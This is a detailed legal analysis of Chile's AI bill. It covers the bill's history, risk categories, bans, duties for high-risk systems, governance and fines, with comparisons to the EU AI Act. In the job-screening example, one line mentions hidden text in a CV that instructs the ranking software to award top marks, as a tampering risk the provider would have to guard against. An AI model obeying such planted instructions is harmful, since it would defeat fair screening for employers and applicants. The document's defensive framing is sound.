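# Chile's 2024 AI bill: risk categories, duties and enforcement

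## Where the bill came from and whom it would bind

Chile's artificial intelligence bill (Boletín 16.821-19, its file number in Congress) would sort uses of AI by risk, ban the most dangerous ones and place duties on the companies and state bodies behind many of the others. President Gabriel Boric's government modeled it on the European Union's AI Act and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 7 May 2024. In December 2026 the bill is still before the Senate, where a committee approved it in general in early November. On 4 December the government of Boric's successor, José Antonio Kast, filed an amendment that would replace the whole bill. There are now three versions: the one Boric's government submitted (the 2024 text), the shorter one the Chamber passed to the Senate in 2025 (the Chamber text), and Kast's replacement (the substitute text).

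### From policy to bill

The Ministry of Science published Chile's first national AI policy, a set of ten-year guidelines, in 2021. That November, UNESCO issued a recommendation on the ethics of AI, and it then devised a method for measuring a country's readiness to carry it out. Chile was the first country to apply the method, with more than 300 people in seven discussion groups, according to the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), the message with which Boric submitted the bill. The results led the Ministry of Science to revise the policy's governance and ethics section. *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), a critical study from the Catholic University of Chile, connects the bill directly to the revised policy of 2024, which set out to build a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI.

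By then, eight deputies from parties as far apart as the Christian Democrats and the Communists had filed their own bill, Boletín 15.869-19, on 24 April 2023, according to *Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a legislative fact sheet from the Facultad de Medicina UC. They based it on the EU's regulation, then still a proposal, but went further. *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (Lagomarsino et al., 2023) would have required a permit from a new National AI Commission to develop, sell, distribute or use an AI system in Chile. The commission would have had 60 days to answer each application. A permit would have lasted five years, and any substantial change to the system would have required a new one. Read literally, the draft would have required even a teacher who opened a chatbot to get a permit, because it counted anyone who uses an AI system as a "user". Developing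 or using a system of unacceptable risk would have carried a prison sentence of at least five years.

The motion mainly started the discussion. The Chamber's committee on the future and science heard about 100 experts on it over eight months, according to slides by Aisén Etcheverry, then science minister, published by the business forum ICARE (2024). A Senate working group consulted more than 100 specialists in parallel, and Etcheverry presented both efforts as sources for the government's bill. That bill kept the motion's idea of risk levels but dropped its permits, commission and prison terms. Congress had merged the motion and the bill by 1 August 2024, and the deputies went on to amend the government's text.

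### How a bill passes, and how far this one has come

A Chilean bill starts in one chamber, moves to the other, and returns to the first if the second has changed it. Chileans call these steps the first, second and third constitutional stages. A list of pending business from the Senado de Chile (2026) includes bills at the second stage and one at the third, where the first chamber considers only the second's amendments. If the chambers still disagree, a joint committee of deputies and senators looks for a compromise.

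Each chamber also votes in two rounds. The first, the vote in general, decides only whether to legislate on the subject, so a senator who votes in favour commits to very little of the bill's wording. The second, the vote in particular, is on the articles, after a committee has dealt with the amendments (*indicaciones*). In June 2026, for example, the Senate approved Kast's large economic reform in general by 26 votes to 23, with one abstention. The bill then returned to committee, where the government hoped to add amendments and win more support (Diario el Día, *Senado aprueba en general la megarreforma de Kast*, 2026).

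The AI bill spent more than a year in its first stage, in the Chamber of Deputies. The day after it arrived, the Chamber asked the Supreme Court for its opinion, and the court replied on 21 June 2024 in its *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024). Boric's government amended its own bill five times during that stage. The Chamber's committee on the future approved the amended bill in May 2025, but it still had to go through the finance committee and a floor vote, according to *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, slides from the Santiago Chamber of Commerce (CCS). By December 2025 the deputies had passed a much shorter bill to the Senate. The 2024 text had ten titles, 31 permanent articles and four transitory ones; Amunátegui and colleagues count six titles, 18 permanent articles and one transitory article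 in the text the Chamber passed.

After the government changed, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported on 30 August 2026 that Kast's ministers would file a complete replacement within days. They did not, and Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported that on 4 November the draft still faced technical, legal and fiscal objections from other parts of the government. The Senate's five-member committee on the future and science, chaired by Rojo Edwards, had waited for the replacement. When it did not arrive, the committee voted on the existing bill and unanimously approved it in general, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*. The committee also set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments, which the government met on the last day. The committee's vote cleared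 the bill for the full Senate, which does not appear to have voted on it since.

### What counts as an AI system

The bill's scope depends mostly on articles 2 and 3. The 2024 text defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. It adds that systems vary in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. Boric's government took this definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which had updated it in 2023.

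The deputies' motion had instead defined AI by listing techniques, from machine learning to Bayesian estimation. Such a list goes out of date and also takes in a good deal of ordinary statistics. The OECD wording avoids the first problem by describing what a system does. But it is broad enough to cover a bank's credit-scoring model, a hospital's image classifier and a general chatbot, and the same rules may be too heavy for one and too light for another, a concern speakers raised at the Chamber's hearings. The bill addresses this by using the definition only to determine which systems it covers. The rules for each system then depend on which of the four risk levels it falls into.

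### Who is an operator

The 2024 text can impose duties on five kinds of person or body, all of which it calls "operators". State bodies, like companies, can be providers and deployers.

| Operator | Who counts | Link with Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (*proveedor*) | Develops an AI system to put it on the market or into service, free or for payment | Launch in Chile; for a provider based abroad, use of the output in Chile |
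| Deployer (*implementador*) | Uses an AI system other than privately | Domicile in Chile; for a deployer based abroad, use of the output in Chile |
| Authorised representative | Accepts a provider's written mandate to meet the provider's duties | Domicile in Chile |
| Importer | Brings to market or into service a system under the name or brand of someone established abroad | Domicile in Chile |
| Distributor | Sells a system in Chile without affecting its properties, and is neither provider nor importer | Domicile in Chile |

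The bill would bind foreign firms if the output of their AI systems is used in Chile. Suppose a retailer in Santiago sends job applications to a company in Madrid, which ranks them with its own software and returns the list. The Madrid company has no office in Chile and has never sold software there, but the bill would cover it because the retailer uses the ranking in Chile. Boric's government said in its message presenting the bill that it wanted to be able to identify someone responsible for each use of AI in the country. A Chilean developer that sells only abroad, however, seems to fall outside the provider rule, which covers local firms only if they launch a system in Chile.

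Two points in the definitions would probably cause trouble. No article requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative in Chile, so the law could bind a firm with no staff or assets there but be hard to enforce against it. Article 3 also defines a sixth role, the "technology provider", who supplies a deployer with software, tools or pre-trained models, but the list of operators omits this role. The definition begins with "every provider", so these suppliers may already count as providers, with all the duties that follow. Or they may only have to help an operator switch off or withdraw a high-risk system that breaks the rules, which is the only task any article gives them. The choice between these readings would greatly affect the duties of a company that sells access to a large pre-trained model.

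The Chamber text may be narrower. According to CNN Chile's account of the Senate's explanation, the bill would apply to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, "national or foreign", domiciled in Chile. If that follows the wording of the Chamber text, the deputies removed the rule about output used in Chile, and the bill would not cover the company in Madrid. But the account may be a loose summary of the old article 2, and one phrase in a news item is not enough evidence of such a large change.

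### The eight principles

Article 4 of the 2024 text requires every operator within the law's scope to observe eight principles, including operators whose systems pose no evident risk:

- Human intervention and oversight: the system respects dignity and personal autonomy, and people can adequately control it.
- Technical robustness and safety: it keeps foreseeable harm to a minimum and withstands both unexpected failures and attempts by outsiders to turn it to unlawful ends.
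- Privacy and data governance: it complies with privacy law and processes only data that meet legal standards of quality and integrity.
- Transparency and explainability: people know that they are dealing with an AI system where this would help them decide about their rights, safety or privacy, and learn, where appropriate, how it reached its result.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and equity: it promotes equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity, and avoids discriminatory effects.
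- Social and environmental well-being: those responsible for it review its long-term effects on society, democracy and the environment.
- Accountability: those who design, develop, operate or deploy it answer for its correct functioning, each in their own role.
- Consumer protection: consumers get fair treatment, truthful and timely information, freedom of choice and safety.

As written, the principles are duties, and some are large. A corner shop that uses an AI tool to forecast its stock would have to review the tool's long-term effects on democracy. But a breach of a principle alone would carry no fine, because the 2024 text's list of infractions covers only banned systems, the rules for high-risk systems and the transparency duties for limited-risk ones. The principles would take effect mainly through the Ministry of Science and the data protection agency that would supervise the law,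 both of which would have to build them into their guidance. Amunátegui and colleagues report that critics at the Chamber's hearings complained that the principles had no material content and that nobody could tell what they would mean when applied. That seems a fair description of the article on its own, though its defenders could reply that the specific rules for high-risk systems, such as those on human oversight and data governance, give several of the principles their content.

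### What falls outside

The 2024 text exempts three areas, each with limits.

The bill exempts AI systems "developed and used" for national defence if the Ministry of Defence lists them in a confidential resolution. A separate regulation from the ministry would set the criteria for listing. Outsiders could therefore debate the criteria but would not know which systems met them. The exemption does not mention the police, so their systems remain covered by the bill, although its ban on real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces makes an exception for public security and criminal prosecution.

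Research, testing and development are exempt until a system goes on the market or into service, provided the work respects fundamental rights. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory could train and evaluate a diagnostic model on stored scans under the exemption, but a trial of the model on patients in a clinic would be subject to the law. Those who cause damage during exempt research remain liable for it.

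Components under free and open-source licences are also exempt, unless a provider sells them or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system. Liability for damage remains here too. The text does not define a component, so a complete open model could count as a component of whatever someone builds with it or as an AI system in its own right. The exception for high-risk systems does not mention banned ones, which looks like a drafting gap. A banned system would still be illegal, but the supplier of an open-source part could claim to be exempt.

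### The copyright exception

Article 31, the last permanent article of the 2024 text, would add an exception to Chile's copyright law (Law 17.336). Anyone could reproduce, adapt, distribute or communicate to the public a lawfully published work without permission or payment, as long as they did so exclusively to extract, compare or classify data from large bodies of works, or to otherwise analyse those data statistically. The use could not be a "concealed exploitation" of the protected works. Boric's government wrote in its message that the change would adapt the law to the large-scale data mining typical of AI training.

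The rule is generous because it does not distinguish universities from companies and gives authors no way to opt out. How far it would protect developers of generative models is less clear, because their use of the works must satisfy the word "exclusively". Training could be described as statistical analysis of many texts or images. An author could answer that its purpose is to make a product that writes or draws in competition with the originals, and that this is a concealed exploitation of them. The article defines neither term, so the courts would have to decide.

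The deputies may have removed the exception. In 2024 it stood under the title on amendments to other laws, and Amunátegui and colleagues don't mention such amendments in their outline of the Chamber text, which runs from scope and definitions to infractions and sanctions. But their outline is only one sentence long, so this is weak evidence. Kast's government has not settled the matter either. Its substitute text would leave the use of protected works for Congress to debate, according to Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*.

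## The four risk categories and what each would require

Article 5 of the 2024 text sorts uses of AI into four categories. The bill would ban uses of unacceptable risk, which are those incompatible with fundamental rights. High-risk systems can harm health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumer rights, especially if they fail or are misused. They would be legal but subject to seven duties. Limited-risk systems carry a minor risk of manipulation, deception or error when people interact with them, and their operators would have some transparency duties to those people. The fourth category, no evident risk, covers all other systems. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024) reports that Etcheverry, Boric's science minister, illustrated the difference in risk by contrasting an algorithm meant to influence emotions with one that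 recommends music.

Companies would classify their own systems. Semanario Local quoted Etcheverry as saying that each company would check its systems against a list of risks instead of submitting them for certification before sale. A system's category can depend on its use. The same face-recognition software might unlock a staff door in one building and pick strangers out of a crowd in another, so its developer cannot always determine the category alone.

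### The seven bans

Article 6 lists the banned systems. The table compares each ban with its counterpart in the EU's 2024 AI Act.

| Ban in the 2024 text | Exception | Main difference from the EU Act |
|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible techniques that lead people to actions that damage their physical or mental health | Authorised therapy with informed consent | The EU also bans deliberately deceptive techniques, and does not limit the harm to health |
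| Exploiting vulnerabilities, such as age, poverty or known personality traits, to change behaviour in harmful ways | None | The EU requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| Biometric categorisation by sensitive data that leads to harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment | Authorised therapy with informed consent | The EU bans inferring certain traits, such as religion or sexual orientation, whatever treatment follows |
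| Social scoring that leads to harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment | None | The EU requires the treatment to be disproportionate, unjustified or unrelated to the context of the data |
| Real-time remote biometric identification on video in public spaces | Police and criminal prosecution | The EU allows police use only for a few purposes and with authorisation |
| Untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or closed-circuit television to build recognition databases | None | Almost none |
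| Inferring emotions in criminal justice, border control, workplaces and schools | None | The EU bans this only at work and in education, and excepts medical and safety uses |

The EU has an eighth ban, on crime prediction based on profiling, which *¿Cuándo “no es no”?* (Cotino Hueso, 2025) lists among the practices prohibited since February 2025. The Chilean bill would leave such systems legal. Its article 3 defines profiling, but no later article uses the term, so the drafters may have copied the definition from the European text without the rule that uses it.

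Some of the Chilean bans are much broader than their titles. The second paragraph of the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities adds systems that are harmful "and/or" affect people's honour, integrity or free sexual development, particularly those of children. The government's message suggests that the drafters were worried about harm to minors online. But because of the "or", a system would only have to be harmful to be banned, and almost any faulty system could meet that test. A court would probably read the paragraph more narrowly, since otherwise the ban would cover the whole high-risk category.

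The ban on social scoring has a similar problem. It covers systems that classify people by their social behaviour, socioeconomic level or personal characteristics in a way that leads to harmful treatment. A bank's credit model does this whenever it contributes to a loan refusal. The article's title, which refers to "generic" social scoring, suggests that the drafters meant an overall rating of a person rather than an assessment for one purpose, but the operative text does not contain that limit. The EU Act avoids most of this problem by banning social scoring only when the treatment is disproportionate or unrelated to the context the data came from.

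The ban on inferring emotions may prohibit useful safety equipment. A mining company might want a camera in the cab to detect when a truck driver is panicking. The EU's safety exception could allow this, but the 2024 text has no such exception. The ban also does not mention biometric data, so it would seem to cover software that guessed employees' moods from their emails. The bill's separate definition of an emotion recognition system covers only inferences from biometric data, but, as Amunátegui and colleagues point out, nothing else in the bill refers to it.

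### The police exception

Chile's proposed ban on real-time biometric identification is stricter than the EU's for companies and much looser for the police. The EU's ban covers only law enforcement. Chile's would also cover everyone else, and article 3 counts private property open to visitors as public space. A shopping centre could not compare every visitor's face with a list of suspected shoplifters, but the police could use the centre's cameras to do so.

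The exception would let the police scan to help prevent, investigate, detect and punish *crímenes* and *simples delitos*, which together are all offences in Chilean law except the most minor. They could also scan to help enforce sentences and protect against threats to public security. They would not need a judge's permission, and the article sets no limit on how long they could scan or how large an area they could cover.

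In the EU, the police may use these remote biometric identification systems for three purposes: to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, such as abduction; to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; and to find suspects in serious crimes from a fixed list. Each use needs authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an emergency the police can start without authorisation, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if the authority refuses. Tapia Hermida (2025) classes remote biometric identification with the practices that the EU generally prohibits but allows under certain conditions.

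Article 6 itself contains none of the EU's safeguards for police use. The Chilean exception applies only to use "strictly" by the authorities and in accordance with the law, so other statutes could impose limits. The police's systems might also count as high-risk and have to meet that category's duties. The ban in article 6 doesn't cover searches of recorded video, so anyone could carry them out without breaking it. The EU treats those searches as high-risk and usually requires the police to get authorisation for them.

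### Who decides what is high-risk

The bill sets out the bans itself but does not include the list of high-risk systems. Article 7 only provides a test: whether a system poses a significant risk of harm to health, safety, constitutional rights, the environment or consumer rights. Article 3 defines a significant risk by its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and its capacity to affect one or more people. These factors are sensible but have no thresholds, so two careful lawyers could disagree about whether the same exam-marking system is high-risk.

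The implementing regulation would settle such cases. The Ministry of Science would have 12 months from the law's publication to issue it, based on a list proposed by the advisory council. Since article 30 applies the seven duties to the systems on the list, article 7 would mainly guide the ministry. A company whose system met the general test but was not on the list could reasonably argue that it had no duties under article 8.

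The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in the law itself. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The Act also classifies AI as high-risk in certain products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The European Commission can amend Annex III without a new law, but only within criteria the Act sets, and the Parliament or the Council can object.

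Chile's approach would make the list easier to update, which has some value when the technology changes every few months. But Congress would vote on the duties without knowing who would have to meet them, and a later government could remove credit scoring or police software from the list by decree if it could defend the choice under article 7.

Chile's senators are debating duties modeled on the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which European companies would not yet have to follow under a proposed delay. As adopted, the Act was to apply these rules to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

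### The seven duties

Article 8 of the 2024 text sets these requirements for high-risk systems:

- Risk management: a continuous process of assessing risks over the system's whole life, with periodic reviews and a plan for failures. Operators that already have a risk procedure because a law or regulator requires one, as banks do, could build this into it.
- Data governance: for systems trained on data, practices suited to the context and purpose, as far as technically possible. The EU is more exact, requiring data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and checked for bias.
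- Technical documentation: intelligible documents that demonstrate compliance with the law. The government's message called this a publicity measure, but the article does not require anyone to publish them.
- Record-keeping: the capacity to log information and security events while the system runs. There is no minimum period for keeping the logs; the EU's is generally six months.
- Transparency: enough openness for operators and the system's "recipients" to reasonably understand how it works, and technical means for operators to interpret its output.
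- Human oversight: a design that lets trained people supervise the system, in proportion to its risks. It must take account of foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: an adequate level of each, with security built in from the start and consistent performance throughout the system's life.

Nearly all of these rules have a counterpart in the EU Act, but the bill does not divide them among operators. Article 8 begins by requiring "high-risk AI systems" to comply, although only a person or organisation can owe a legal duty. Most of the rules concern design and development, which suggests that they apply to the provider. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool probably cannot redesign it, but the hospital is also an operator and article 8 does not exempt it.

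The EU has separate lists of duties for providers and deployers, and this difference from Chile's 2024 bill matters most for human oversight. European deployers must assign competent, trained people to supervise a high-risk system. The Chilean bill requires only that such supervision be possible, so a hospital could buy a system with excellent controls and assign nobody to supervise it.

Article 8 would also allow different standards for different types and sizes of operator, with particular attention to small firms. This could reduce paperwork for a small start-up, but it makes less sense for accuracy, since an unreliable diagnosis is just as dangerous to a patient when the software comes from a small company. In addition to the seven listed requirements, Article 7 would require high-risk systems to try to respect the fundamental rights of those they affect, and to prevent stereotypes and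 the degradation of people who interact with them.

### Withdrawal and monitoring

If a high-risk system already in use does not comply with the rules, article 9 would require the operator to take immediate steps to switch it off, withdraw it from the market or recall it. EU law also lets the provider correct the fault, an option the Chilean article does not mention. Article 9 would apply in the same way to a dangerous error and to a badly written manual. The operator would have to set out these steps in advance in its risk management system, which might leave room for milder measures in minor cases. The implementing regulation could also specify milder measures.

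Article 10 would make deployers monitor high-risk systems after sale. They would have to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, so that operators could tell whether it still met the requirements of article 8. Giving this duty to deployers looks like a drafting mistake. In the EU the provider does the monitoring, partly with data from deployers, because it knows how the system works and can compare results across customers. The Chilean article also refers to data "provided by deployers", which would be odd wording if deployers did the monitoring themselves. But the government's message describes the duty in the same way, so the drafters may have intended it.

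### Limited risk and no evident risk

A typical limited-risk system would be a chatbot. Article 12 requires providers and deployers to "endeavour" (*procurar*) to ensure that people are told, clearly and in time, that they are dealing with AI, except where this is obvious from the context. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crimes are exempt, unless the public uses them to report offences.

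Article 11 has the same weak verb, which makes the duty hard to enforce. A company whose chatbot passed for a human employee could say that it had tried to add a notice. Under EU law, providers must ensure that people are informed. The EU also requires labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on synthetic images, audio, video and text. Chile's 2024 bill has no equivalent requirements. A separate bill in Chile's Congress (Boletín 17.795-19) covers realistic imitations of people's image, body or voice.

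This modest duty would depend on the implementing regulation, which also has to list the limited-risk systems. Systems with no evident risk would have to follow only the bill's eight general principles. On paper, the EU requires slightly less. Razquin Lizarraga (2024) notes that EU rules link systems of minimal or no risk only to voluntary codes of conduct.

### What the bill leaves out

Before selling a high-risk system, European providers must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. The 2024 text has no such step. Amunátegui and colleagues report that some critics at the Chamber's hearings warned of a long approval process, while the Ministry of Science maintained in 2025 that the bill required no prior authorisation. The ministry was right about the 2024 text. But companies would still have to do much of the work before launch, because the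 documents that accompany a system must show that it complies. The difference from Europe is also smaller than it sounds, because providers there can assess most Annex III systems themselves.

The lack of a public register may matter more. The EU requires providers to enter most high-risk systems in a database, much of it open to the public, and public authorities must register their use of them. Chile's supervisor would have no such list. According to Amunátegui and colleagues, experts consulted on the bill in 2024 doubted that companies that could not afford to comply would admit to using AI. Companies would classify their own systems without having to register them, so they could easily avoid disclosing that use.

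The bill also has no separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots. The EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the largest models, identified mainly by whether training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also assess and reduce serious risks. The 2024 bill would regulate general-purpose models only according to how people use them, and some critics argue that such models can't be classified by use.

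### Example: screening job applications

Suppose the Madrid company from the earlier example now licenses its CV-ranking software to the retailer in Santiago, which runs the program itself and interviews only the highest-scoring applicants. The Madrid company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

A tool that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk. Chile's constitution forbids discrimination at work that is not based on ability or suitability, and a biased ranking could shut the same people out of one job after another. The EU's annex names software that filters job applications. But the tool's category would depend on the ministry's list. If the ministry left recruitment out, the tool would most likely fall into the lowest category, and even the notice for chatbots would not apply, because applicants never interact with it.

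If the tool is on the list, the Madrid company would have to:

- assess, before and after launch, whether the ranking puts groups such as women or older applicants at a disadvantage;
- use training data suited to Chilean shop jobs, where the schools and employers on a CV differ from those in Spain;
- document the system, and build in logs;
- enable the retailer to interpret a score, and a trained recruiter to supervise the ranking;
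- protect the program against tampering, such as hidden text in a CV that instructs it to award top marks.

The retailer would have to set up and document the monitoring. For example, it could compare the shares of male and female applicants who reach an interview. If the ranking turned out to break the rules, both firms would have to act to take it out of use. But the retailer might struggle to find out why the scores were skewed, because no article obliges the Madrid company to share its test results.

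Applicants would have weaker rights than in the EU, which requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them and, in many cases, gives those people a right to an explanation. Articles 8 to 12 of the 2024 text do not clearly grant either right. An applicant could argue that "recipient", the bill's word for someone who must be able to understand the system, includes applicants, but it could equally mean the retailer's staff.

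Two of the bans could also affect the software. It classifies people by their personal characteristics, and rejection harms them, so on a literal reading it is social scoring. That reading would outlaw most automated recruitment, which the government surely did not intend. If the Madrid company added a feature that judged applicants' enthusiasm from video interviews, it might also break the ban on inferring emotions in workplaces. It is unclear from the article whether a remote interview counts as taking place in a workplace.

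### What the deputies changed

The Chamber text keeps the four categories but moves them to article 6, which Amunátegui and colleagues quote in full. It always classifies "uses", whereas the 2024 text sometimes classifies uses and sometimes systems. It defines a use broadly, as the development, testing, distribution or launch of a system, or any other activity by an operator. The ban on unacceptable uses now covers distribution as well as placing systems on the market and putting them into service.

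The largest visible change is to the high-risk category. The deputies removed health, safety, the environment and consumer rights from its definition, leaving only significant risk to fundamental rights. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because Chile's constitution protects life, physical integrity and the right to an unpolluted environment. Consumer protection loses the most. For example, a shopping assistant that steered customers towards overpriced goods could have been high-risk under the 2024 text but would be much harder to fit into the new definition.

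It is less clear how far the deputies changed the bans and the seven duties. The Senate's summary, as reported by CNN Chile in November 2026, still includes bans on social scoring, harmful manipulation and real-time biometric recognition in public, the last with only "very qualified" exceptions. The 2024 text had a broad exception for police, so the deputies may have narrowed it, or the Senate may have understated its breadth.

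The summary also mentions stricter obligations for AI in education, employment, health and public order. The 2024 text has no such list. If the Chamber text has one, the retailer's CV-ranking tool would be high-risk by law, without any action by the ministry. But the phrase may only describe where the Senate expects the strictest rules to apply.

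## Who would apply the law, and with what penalties

Under the 2024 text, three bodies would apply the law. A new Technical Advisory Council on AI would propose the lists of high-risk and limited-risk systems, and the Ministry of Science would issue the implementing regulation containing them. The Personal Data Protection Agency (the Agency), which Law 21.719 created in 2024, would supervise operators and fine those that break the rules.

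The rules would take effect in stages. The law would come into force on the first working day of the year after its publication, possibly before the ministry's 12-month deadline for issuing the regulation. If the law were published in June 2027, the bans would apply from January 2028, but companies might have to wait until June 2028 to learn which systems counted as high-risk. If it were published in the last week of December, it would come into force within days.

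### The advisory council

The council would have 15 members besides its chair, who would be the Minister of Science or an official chosen by the minister.

| Members | Whom they represent | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The ministries of public security, foreign affairs, defence and economy; the Finance Ministry's digital government secretariat; the telecommunications undersecretariat; the National Cybersecurity Agency; the Agency | The head of each body |
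| 3 | Academics in law and technology, in AI or data science, and in cybersecurity or data protection | The Minister of Science, for two years |
| 2 | The technology industry | The Minister of Science, for two years |
| 2 | Civil society organisations | The Minister of Science, for two years |

None of them would be paid for this work. Half of the state seats would go to security, defence or foreign affairs bodies, and none to the ministries of health, education or labour, although many high-risk systems would probably be in those fields.

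The council could meet with nine members and decide by a majority of those present, with the chair breaking ties. Article 14 leaves some doubt about whether the chair counts as a member, because it has the minister "preside" over a council "made up of" the other 15. If the chair counts, the eight state members and the chair could hold a valid meeting without any outsiders. If not, they would need one outsider to attend. In either case, five votes could be enough to approve a list.

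The minister could also ignore the list, because the council only advises and no article obliges the ministry to follow its proposals. Outsiders would have more influence over the council's internal rules, which three quarters of the members must approve. With every seat filled, that means 12 votes, at least three of them from outside the state.

Article 16 would exclude anyone who has certain criminal convictions, has lost a public post for poor performance or misconduct, or is dependent on illegal drugs. It has no rule on conflicts of interest, so an industry member could vote on whether to list their employer's product as high-risk, unless other laws on public integrity prevented it.

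Amunátegui and colleagues report that the deputies removed the council from the bill, and that its composition was criticized at the Chamber's hearings. It is unclear who would draw up the list under the Chamber text. If the deputies kept the implementing regulation, the ministry would presumably write the list alone. If they put a list in the law itself, either body would have less to do. It is also unclear who would supervise compliance. The outline of the Chamber text by Amunátegui and colleagues includes infractions and sanctions, which the Agency is the most likely body to impose. But the outline does not name the Agency or mention a title on governance, which is where the 2024 text sets out the Agency's powers.

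### What the Agency could do

Article 19 of the 2024 text would let the Agency demand any information it needed from an operator. The Agency could summon the operator's managers, advisers and employees to testify, along with anyone else who knew relevant facts. It would also rule on complaints from people harmed by a system, decide whether an operator had broken the law, and impose the fine.

Boric's government chose the Agency because every AI system works by using data, according to the message from the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia. This is a good reason for systems that process personal data, such as the CV-ranking tool. It is weaker for software that balances an electricity grid or looks for cracks in a mine tunnel, which may use no personal data. To supervise those systems, the Agency would need engineers as well as privacy lawyers. But Chile has no ready alternative.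 *AI laws and regulation in Chile*, a guide from the international law firm CMS, notes that no single authority oversees AI there today, and that several bodies share the work depending on the legal question.

Article 19 does not expressly let the Agency order an operator to switch a system off. Article 9 leaves that step to the operator, although a court could order it in a civil case. An operator that disagreed with the Agency might therefore keep the system running while it paid or contested a fine.

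### Infractions and fines

The 2024 text has three grades of infraction and sets fines in monthly tax units (UTM), a peso amount that rises with inflation. One UTM was worth 72,802 pesos in December 2026.

| Grade | Infraction | Maximum in Chile | Maximum in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (*leve*) | Breaking the transparency rules for limited-risk systems | 5,000 UTM: 364 million pesos, about US$350,000 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
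| Serious (*grave*) | Breaking the seven rules for high-risk systems | 10,000 UTM: 728 million pesos, about US$700,000 | €15 million or 3% |
| Very serious (*gravísima*) | Putting a banned system into service or using one | 20,000 UTM: 1.46 billion pesos, about US$1.4 million | €35 million or 7% |

The EU applies the higher of the two figures, or the lower for small and medium-sized firms. Its fixed maximum for a banned system is more than 25 times the Chilean one, and the gap grows with the size of the company. A firm with annual sales of €10 billion could face a fine of €700 million in Europe and about €1.3 million in Chile. The Chilean ceiling would not rise with an operator's sales, but the Agency would consider them when setting a fine below it, along with how long the breach lasted, how many people it affected, and whether the operator had limited the harm and cooperated with the authorities.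 A fine of US$1.4 million could close a Chilean start-up but would have little effect on a large foreign developer.

Article 24, which lists the infractions, omits the duties in article 9 (withdrawing a system that breaks the rules), article 10 (monitoring after sale) and article 13 (warning people about serious incidents). The omission of article 9 matters least, because a high-risk system that should come off the market is by definition breaking the rules, usually those in article 8. The Agency could fine the operator for that breach and increase the amount for each month it continued. A deployer that never set up monitoring would be harder to fine. The Agency could argue that the continuous risk assessment in article 8 includes monitoring, but the bill treats them as separate duties.

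Two other omissions could weaken enforcement. The Agency could demand information, but refusing to provide it is not an infraction. Refusal could only increase a fine for another infraction, and the Agency would find that fine harder to justify without the information, so an operator with something to hide might withhold it. The bill also prohibits placing a banned system on the market, but article 24 punishes only putting it into service or using it. A distributor that had advertised a banned system but not supplied it to anyone could claim that no fine applied.

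Article 25 sets fines only for minor, serious and very serious infractions, and only article 24 defines those grades. The Agency might argue that article 25 begins by making breaches of "the precepts of this law" punishable, which could include all of these duties. But a court would probably hesitate to let the Agency assign a grade itself.

Several cross-references are also wrong:

- Article 19 refers to the sanctions in article 24, but these are in article 25.
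- Article 30 asks the regulation to specify the rules for limited-risk systems "in article 10", which is about monitoring high-risk systems.
- The second transitory article suspends certain rules until the ministry issues "the regulation of article 25". Article 25 sets the fines and provides for no regulation.

The first two errors are harmless, since the intended meaning is clear. An operator could use the third to argue in its defence that the fines cannot apply until the ministry issues a regulation that no article requires. A court would probably read the reference to mean article 30, but Congress could avoid the dispute by correcting the number.

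Olmos and Rivera report that Kast's substitute text would leave penalties to sectoral and general laws, so the fines may be dropped in the current debate.

### From the charge to the Supreme Court

Suppose the ministry has put recruitment tools on the high-risk list, and a rejected applicant complains to the Agency that the retailer's CV-ranking software marks women down. The Agency could open a case in response to the complaint, or on its own initiative if it had read about the problem in the press. It would appoint an official to investigate and send the Madrid company, as the provider, a statement of the facts and of the rules it had allegedly broken.

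The company would have 15 working days to reply. If it disputed important facts, the Agency could open a ten-day period for evidence. The company might ask for an independent test of the ranking. The Agency would have to agree if the test was relevant and necessary, or give reasons for refusing. Ten days is little time for a statistical audit of a hiring model, so both sides would probably have to prepare their evidence in advance.

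The whole procedure could last no more than six months, although the bill does not specify what happens if the Agency misses that deadline. In its final decision, the Agency would have to address each of the company's arguments. Because the Agency would investigate, bring the charges and decide the case, the company would get an independent hearing only in court.

A party fined by the Agency could challenge the decision before a Court of Appeals within 15 days of receiving it. The court could suspend the decision if enforcing it might cause irreparable harm. The Agency would have ten working days to submit a report, and the court could then hear evidence before upholding, cancelling or changing the fine. The losing side could appeal within ten working days to the Supreme Court, which would decide without a hearing.

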